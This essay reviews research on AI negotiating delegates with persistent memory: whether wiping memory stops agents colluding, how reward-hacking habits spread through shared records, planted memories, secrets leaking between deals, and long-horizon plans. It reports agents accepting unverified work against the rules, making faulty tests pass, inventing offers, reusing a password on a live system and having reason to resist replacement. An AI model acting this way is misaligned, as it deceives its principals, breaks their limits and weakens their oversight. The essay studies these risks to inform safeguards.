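*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested resets directly. Two agents checked each other's work on small programming tasks over a series of episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner had done it. But the log never fitted in the messages the agents could send, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. Accepting usually earned more points, because agents were scored on whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted anyway.

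Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted, based on 15 saved histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
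| Fine for each breach, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, one agent's memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one memory wiped | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both memories wiped | 12 | 79 | 16 |

The collusion continued after the reward for it was removed, and only a full wipe of at least one agent's memory reliably ended it. When only one agent was wiped, the other still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts without the reward, depending on the model, while the wiped agent never did. A seller that resets its own delegate would stop that delegate from colluding, but the buyer's delegate would still be prone to collude.

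If the reward continued, collusion could return even after both wipes, and in DeepSeek pairs this took only a few episodes. In the swaps where one agent kept its memory, the fresh agent always began by rejecting, so the habit might never form if a principal wiped its delegate after every deal, though Cahyono didn't test wiping that often. The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and made some of the work faulty, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

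One of Cahyono's smaller tests comes close to testing the worry that delegates will trade favours at their principals' expense. An agent told its partner that its own work might be wrong, pointed out that it had accepted the partner's last piece, and asked for the same in return. GPT-6-Luna agents with a history of collusion accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 such cases, compared with none of 27 for fresh agents. The agents with that history had learned to waive a rule they couldn't satisfy, but this rarely extended to knowingly helping each other cheat.

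Resets did less to lower prices. In a pilot based on Fish and colleagues' market, three of five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers settled on high prices. When Cahyono replaced both sellers in each of those pairs with fresh copies, the old prices disappeared, but the new sellers opened near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price. In a second pilot, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and matched the last price. A record can therefore restore a price even if no agent remembers how it came about, and the principal may not control that record.

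Collusion over prices may also be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two sellers using DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 7% when one seller had less access to the other's past prices. It reached 36% with three sellers but fell to 3% with five. Garra found that a written warning reduced high prices, but that fines proportional to the expected harm, or another active seller in the market, worked better.

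*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) is the closest of these experiments to negotiation. Language models made offers to buy and sell, and the sellers could message each other. The sellers colluded less under regulatory oversight, and sooner and more strongly under pressure to raise profits. None of these studies had one buyer's delegate and one seller's delegate bargain over a series of deals.

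### Habits that nobody chose

An agent that learns from its own records may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the seller's delegate scores each tactic by how often it closes a deal, using the formula from Zhang and colleagues' sales agent. An early discount closes nine deals in ten at a price of 48, so it scores 10/12, or 0.83. Waiting until the eighth turn closes six in ten at 57, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. With costs of 43, the discount earns an average of 4.5 per attempt and waiting earns 8.4. The delegate will come to prefer the less profitable discount, even though its records are accurate and nobody told it to give money away.

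*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of drift, gives a medical example. A user reports that caffeine relieved a headache, and the assistant stores this as a success and repeats the advice where it may do harm. The benchmark covers 36 types of risk in seven fields and gives agents a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports experiments with agents that stored their past successes and failures. Some became less careful about safety as their memories grew, and some began to put good ratings ahead of what users needed. In a customer-service test, the agent behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. A seller who stops checking a delegate with memory after a month of successful tests could miss such a change.

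The changes seen in negotiation have been milder. The learning program AgentFO2 got noticeably worse during Renting's 1,000-round tournament, and most of the shopkeeping agents in *E-Commerce Bench* captured less of the bargaining range late in the year. Both cases show worse bargaining rather than a change in goals. The harm to the principal may be similar, but a fall in profits is easier to notice than a change in what the delegate is willing to do.

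### Cheating that carries over

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating passes from one task to the next. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to get past a test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Among GPT-5.6-luna agents, 7% of those working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record.

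Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record.

| How the agent reached the second problem | Accepted cheat in view on the first | Empty record on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same conversation | 70% cheated | 32% cheated |
| Fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% cheated | 32% cheated |

An agent that kept its whole conversation was far more likely to cheat again if it had seen a cheat succeed. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The remaining 7-point difference could be chance, with 168 agents in each group. This supports replacing the delegate and giving its successor a short file. But about a third of the agents cheated on the second problem even without seeing an earlier cheat, and a reset or a better file would not change that.

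Notes are safer than transcripts only if they leave out the cheating code. When the record included that code and labelled it as accepted, 72 of 84 agents copied it even when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Adding a correction that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat would work better.

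The habit was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256 where nothing was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Vaid's experiments had no counterpart, price or mandate, and an agent had to cheat to pass every test. A negotiator can usually get a reasonable deal honestly, so it may be less tempted to cheat. Bargaining also doesn't automatically label conduct as approved, though a signed deal might have the same effect. Suppose the seller forbids its delegate to invent rival offers. In March the delegate invents one anyway and gets a price of 58, and the file records both the invented offer and the price. April's delegate could take this record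 as permission to do the same. Vaid's results make that plausible, but nobody has tested it in a negotiation.

A reset removes any drift that comes from stored experience. The drift can return if the principal's record describes methods as well as results, so facts about the buyer are safer to pass on than accounts of what worked. If an account of a forbidden tactic has to stay on file for legal reasons, the principal can keep it somewhere the delegate can't read.

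### Planted memories

A counterpart writes about half of every negotiation transcript, so a delegate that stores transcripts also stores whatever the counterpart wants it to read next time. Some of this is ordinary persuasion, as when a buyer repeats every month that its board never approves more than 50 and hopes the seller will remember. Contamination goes further by disguising the planted text as something the delegate should trust, such as an instruction from its principal or a lesson from an earlier deal. The company that supplies the delegate could also contaminate its memory by shipping it with notes that recommend the company's own payment service.

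*Authorization Before Context* (2026) cites studies that demonstrate attacks on the memories of language-model agents. Some attacks work through ordinary conversation, others use false records of past experience, and others plant text that takes effect only later. These studies concern agents in general rather than negotiators.

Fish and colleagues tested how much one sentence in a pricing agent's notes can change the prices it sets. They went back to earlier points in their runs, replaced the agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set a new price. Over 3,024 such tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights may have had some effect of its own, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence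 moved prices in opposite directions. The researchers planted the sentences themselves, so the test measures the effect of a sentence already in the notes, not how easily a competitor could get it there.

A memory can also be harmful when everything in it is true. In *E-Commerce Bench*, any record that listed only agreed prices made the swindlers look like good deals.

Wiping the delegate's memory deletes planted content along with everything else, while deleting only the part that looks suspicious is less reliable. In eight of nine cases in Cahyono's experiments, agents kept colluding after one part of their memory was removed. Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement colluded in 96% of episodes even after Cahyono deleted the messages containing that agreement, probably because the agents had restated it elsewhere. A planted claim could survive in the same way if it were copied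 from a transcript into a summary, and then into advice drawn from the summary.

A record kept by the principal carries this risk too if software fills it from transcripts. Marking every statement with its source would help keep "the buyer says its limit is 50" from turning into "the buyer's limit is 50". It would also help to take prices, deliveries and payments from the principal's own accounts, which the counterpart can't edit. Contaminated memory could plausibly affect a later negotiation, but nobody seems to have documented a case so far.

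### One deal's secrets in another

A seller's delegate learns things in each deal that other customers shouldn't hear. It may know that one buyer paid 58, that another is about to change suppliers, and that its own principal needs cash by June. If it remembers this when it deals with a third buyer the next day, it may mention some of it, perhaps only to sound well informed.

The chance of a slip grows with the number of secrets. If a delegate had a 2% chance of revealing each of 20 old secrets, and the slips were independent, it would have a 33% chance of revealing at least one. Some models in Liu's benchmark often revealed their principal's limit, but they needed that information for the current deal, so they might reveal old secrets either more or less often.

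The measured rates of leakage between contexts come from personal assistants. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports results from two benchmarks. In CIMemories, assistants built on leading models shared personal details where they didn't belong at rates of up to 69%. In PersistBench, the median failure rate for carrying information from one area of a user's life into another was 53%. An assistant that mentions a user's divorce in an email to a landlord makes the same kind of mistake as a delegate that tells one buyer what another paid. But benchmark designers choose situations that invite mistakes, so these rates don't predict how often a delegate would leak information.

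An agent can also leak something nobody told it. Suppose a buyer mentions a delivery date and a haulier mentions which factory is closing that week. Neither fact is secret, but an agent that remembers both may work out that the buyer is in trouble and reveal this in an offer to someone else. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for hidden privacy risks that arise across sessions. Instructions to keep particular facts secret won't prevent such leaks, because the principal doesn't know in advance what the agent will infer.

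Ordinary tests can miss the risks that persistent memory adds. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent that sees an administrator's password while working on a test system and uses it four days later on the live one. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they clear the agent's memory between tasks. A seller that tests its delegate in separate practice sessions would miss such failures for the same reason.

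This is the risk that a reset handles best, because a delegate can't reveal information it never had. A record held by the principal restores only the information the principal puts in it. If the seller keeps one file per buyer and gives each delegate only the file for the buyer it is about to face, a careless delegate can embarrass the seller with that buyer but can't reveal information about the others. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* mentions a framework that similarly separates private memories from shared ones and controls who can use each. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, the only controls that cover what an agent infers across sessions are those on how information flows through a system.

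Keeping separate files gives a delegate a worse idea of the market price than it would have if it knew what every other buyer paid. The seller can pass on most of that information by giving an average over many buyers, but if the average covers only two, each can work out almost exactly what the other paid.

### Losing today to win later

In March, the seller's delegate could get 56 but accepts 50, because the buyer's delegate promises to pay 58 instead of 56 each month from April to July. The seller gives up 6 in March and gains 8 over the next four months, so it might well approve. But if the mandate covers only March, the delegate is pursuing something beyond it.

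The problem remains even with the seller's approval, because a price of 50 in March could mean that the delegate made a sound investment, bargained badly or did the buyer's delegate a favour. Until the summer, the seller can't tell which and has only the delegate's own account. An agent that is allowed to justify any loss by a later gain is hard to hold to a limit. The delegate also has the sort of reason to avoid replacement that Drexler wanted to design out, because its plan fails if the seller replaces it in May.

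Pricing experiments show that the time horizon in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour a lot. Keppo and colleagues told some sellers to consider future profits and others to consider only immediate ones. Pairs of patient sellers priced 22% above the competitive level, mixed pairs priced 10% above it, and short-sighted pairs priced at about the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues found agents that turned down a profitable price cut. They inferred, partly from the agents' written reasoning, that the agents expected the rival to respond with lower prices later, but they warn that this reasoning may not reveal the real cause.

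A weaker instruction had no such effect. Fish and colleagues asked agents to maximise profits over many periods but to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that preference, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a principal should leave later deals out of the delegate's task instead of asking it to care less about them.

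Training a program to seek long-run profit isn't enough to produce such plans. Bichler and colleagues also tested PPO, a standard training method that aims to maximise total reward over time, and the program's prices mostly moved towards the competitive level. People set the agents' horizons in all these experiments, and Equalist's designers chose its plan of doing people an early favour and asking for one back. None of this is evidence that having a memory will lead an agent with a one-deal task to develop longer-term aims.

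Wiping a delegate's memory doesn't remove a long-term goal, and can make matters worse. If the seller tells each new delegate to maximise long-run profit and wipes its memory every month, each delegate may give up 6 to win goodwill without knowing when to start benefiting from it. Over a year, that would cost the seller 72. The seller should therefore give the delegate a shorter-term goal whenever it wipes the memory.

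A record that mentions March's sacrifice can also revive the plan. A seller that wants to invest in the relationship can make that decision itself and write it into the mandate. It might let March's delegate go down to 50 in return for a written commitment to pay 58 from April onward, then instruct April's delegate to ask for 58.
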